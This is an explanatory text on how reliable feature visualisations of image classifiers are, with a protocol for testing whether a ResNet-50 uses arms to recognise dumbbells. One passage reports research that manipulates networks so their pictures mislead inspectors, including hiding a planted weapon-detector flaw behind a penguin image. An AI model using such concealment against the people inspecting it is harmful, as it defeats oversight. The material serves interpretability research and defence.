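A visualisation method that passes a test on one network can still produce misleading pictures on another. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They added components to a network that barely affected its response to photographs but dominated its response to synthetic images. In GoogLeNet, this changed all the class pictures, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

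Someone who inspects the architecture could notice such additions, so Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned the existing weights instead. They altered a ResNet-50 so that the picture for "wolf spider" showed the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian, although the network still recognised wolf spiders. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In the weapon detector, they replaced the picture of a rifle with one that resembled a penguin, which would have hidden the planted flaw from anyone who relied on pictures alone.

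As a defence, Geirhos and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. For the altered rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same as before, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian now came first. The defence works here because the manipulation was designed to preserve responses to photographs. They point out that other researchers have also manipulated which photographs rank highest, so agreement between the two kinds of image does not guarantee that they show what the network encodes.

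Most people who invert a network have no reason to suspect tampering. The experiments still matter to them because they show that a network can classify photographs accurately even when its synthetic images misrepresent what it encodes. They do not establish whether this happens in ordinary networks.

### Comparing how photographs and synthetic images are processed

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this. They took synthetic images for the classes of an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared their activations with those of photographs, layer by layer. If r(A, B) is the average correlation between the activations of two groups of images, the normalised similarity is

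(r(synthetic, same class) − r(different classes)) / (r(same class) − r(different classes))

The terms without "synthetic" compare photographs with photographs. A value of 1 means a synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, correlations of 0.34 for the synthetic image, 0.5 within the class and 0.3 between classes would give a value of 0.2.

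The similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Strange colours and textures could account for the low similarity in the early layers even if the images show objects correctly. That explanation is less convincing for the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to object parts.

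The test covers one method and one network, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing it would not prove an image trustworthy. Passing would be particularly weak evidence when a method already matches activations. Görgün and colleagues optimise VITAL's images to reproduce the activations of class photographs, so a high similarity would partly be a result of that optimisation.

### What a maximum can and cannot determine

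Geirhos and colleagues also describe a mathematical limit on predicting a function f from its extremes. They suppose that someone knows exactly which images give f its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, and must predict f(x) for a new image. For neural networks in general, the best guarantee comes from always guessing the midpoint of the two values, which can be wrong by up to half the function's range. This is because every network has a counterpart with the same two extreme images that behaves so differently on other images that no method of predicting from the extremes can do better on both networks.

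Even linear functions cause trouble. Take an image with two pixels between 0 and 1, and compare

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions are highest when the two pixels are white and lowest when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The extreme images therefore don't show which pixel matters more. A squared-norm penalty would help here, because it would make the best image proportional to the weights, with the more important pixel brighter. For a deep network, however, a penalised image is still only one input to a complicated function.

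The theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks, but pictures may still be useful for the networks people actually train. Participants in the 2020 study used them to predict responses with accuracy well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Regularisation as an interpretation made in advance

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, raises an objection that applies even if nobody tampers with the network. Without regularisation, inversion produces noise that people cannot interpret. A natural-image prior makes the result readable by expressing the network's internal state in terms of natural images. The researcher has therefore decided what form an answer may take before looking at the picture. Offert recommends showing many images rather than a single image of an internal state.

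The objection is strongest when the prior can supply the proposed cue, as a generator can, and weaker when the prior contains nothing about that cue. Making many images helps only if they come from different priors, since a hundred images made with the same generator can share a detail that comes from the generator rather than the classifier.

One reply is that a hypothesis need not come from a neutral source, as long as the test is independent of that source. The best-known example is *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells that had muscular arms attached. Their prior encouraged neighbouring pixels to be similar and contained no information about arms. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

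Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, would call the arm a spurious cue, like a highway behind a car, because it often appears with a dumbbell but does not make the object a dumbbell. The picture alone cannot show how much the network depends on the arm when classifying photographs. But it suggests that the dumbbell score should fall if we remove the arm from a photograph and leave the dumbbell in place.

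### A protocol for the dumbbell class

Suppose a researcher inverts a ResNet-50, sees arms in the dumbbell images and proposes that the network uses arms to recognise dumbbells. Before testing this hypothesis, the researcher should write it down, along with the results that would count against it. The researcher should also choose the inversion settings using classes other than dumbbells.

The photographs for the later steps should not come from the training set. The most useful measure is the dumbbell logit minus the highest other logit, because the probability may stay close to 1 even when the evidence for a dumbbell weakens.

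| Step | Result that would count against the reading |
|---|---|
| Generate 15 pictures, using five seeds at each of three penalty weights that span a hundredfold range | Arms appear at only one weight or in only a few seeds |
| Check the target network's score and compare it with those of dumbbell photographs | "Dumbbell" does not rank first in the pictures with arms |
| Make pictures of teapots and other unrelated objects with the same settings, mix them with the dumbbell pictures, and ask people who do not know the hypothesis to mark any arms | People mark arms about as often in the unrelated classes |
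| Sort a varied collection of photographs by dumbbell score and inspect both the top and the middle of the range | Dumbbells on racks score as high as dumbbells in hands |
| Cover the arm in 100 photographs, and in a second copy cover an equally large patch of background at a similar distance from the dumbbell | The lead falls no more when the arm is covered |
| Add arms to photographs without dumbbells, and add other objects of the same size for comparison | Arms raise the dumbbell score no more than the other objects |
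| Retrain the network with many armless dumbbells, repeat the covering test to confirm that it now depends less on arms, and invert it with the same settings | Arms appear as often as before |

Testing whether other networks recognise an image is useful for finding failed pictures, but it should not decide whether the image shows what the original network encodes. Even if a second network does not recognise the dumbbell, the first may still depend on an unusual cue. The Inception score does not help here, because it measures neither whether arms appear in the image nor how this network responds to them.

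Covering parts of the image is the most direct test. If covering the arm lowers the lead by 2.0 on average and covering the background lowers it by 0.3, the result is consistent with the reading. If the drops are 2.0 and 1.9, the patch itself probably causes them. The researcher should repeat the test with blurred patches, because a plain square is also an unnatural input.

A test with people can then measure whether the synthetic pictures help them predict the network's scores. One group sees the synthetic pictures, another sees strongly activating photographs, and a third sees neither. Each group then guesses which covered copy keeps the higher dumbbell score. If the first group does no better than the second, the interpretation of the pictures may still be correct, but photographs would have been just as useful.

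The results may also be mixed. Arms might appear in every synthetic picture and raise the dumbbell score of photographs without dumbbells, while covering the arms in dumbbell photographs leaves that score unchanged. The researcher could then claim only that arms count as evidence for a dumbbell when none is visible, not that the network needs arms to recognise one.
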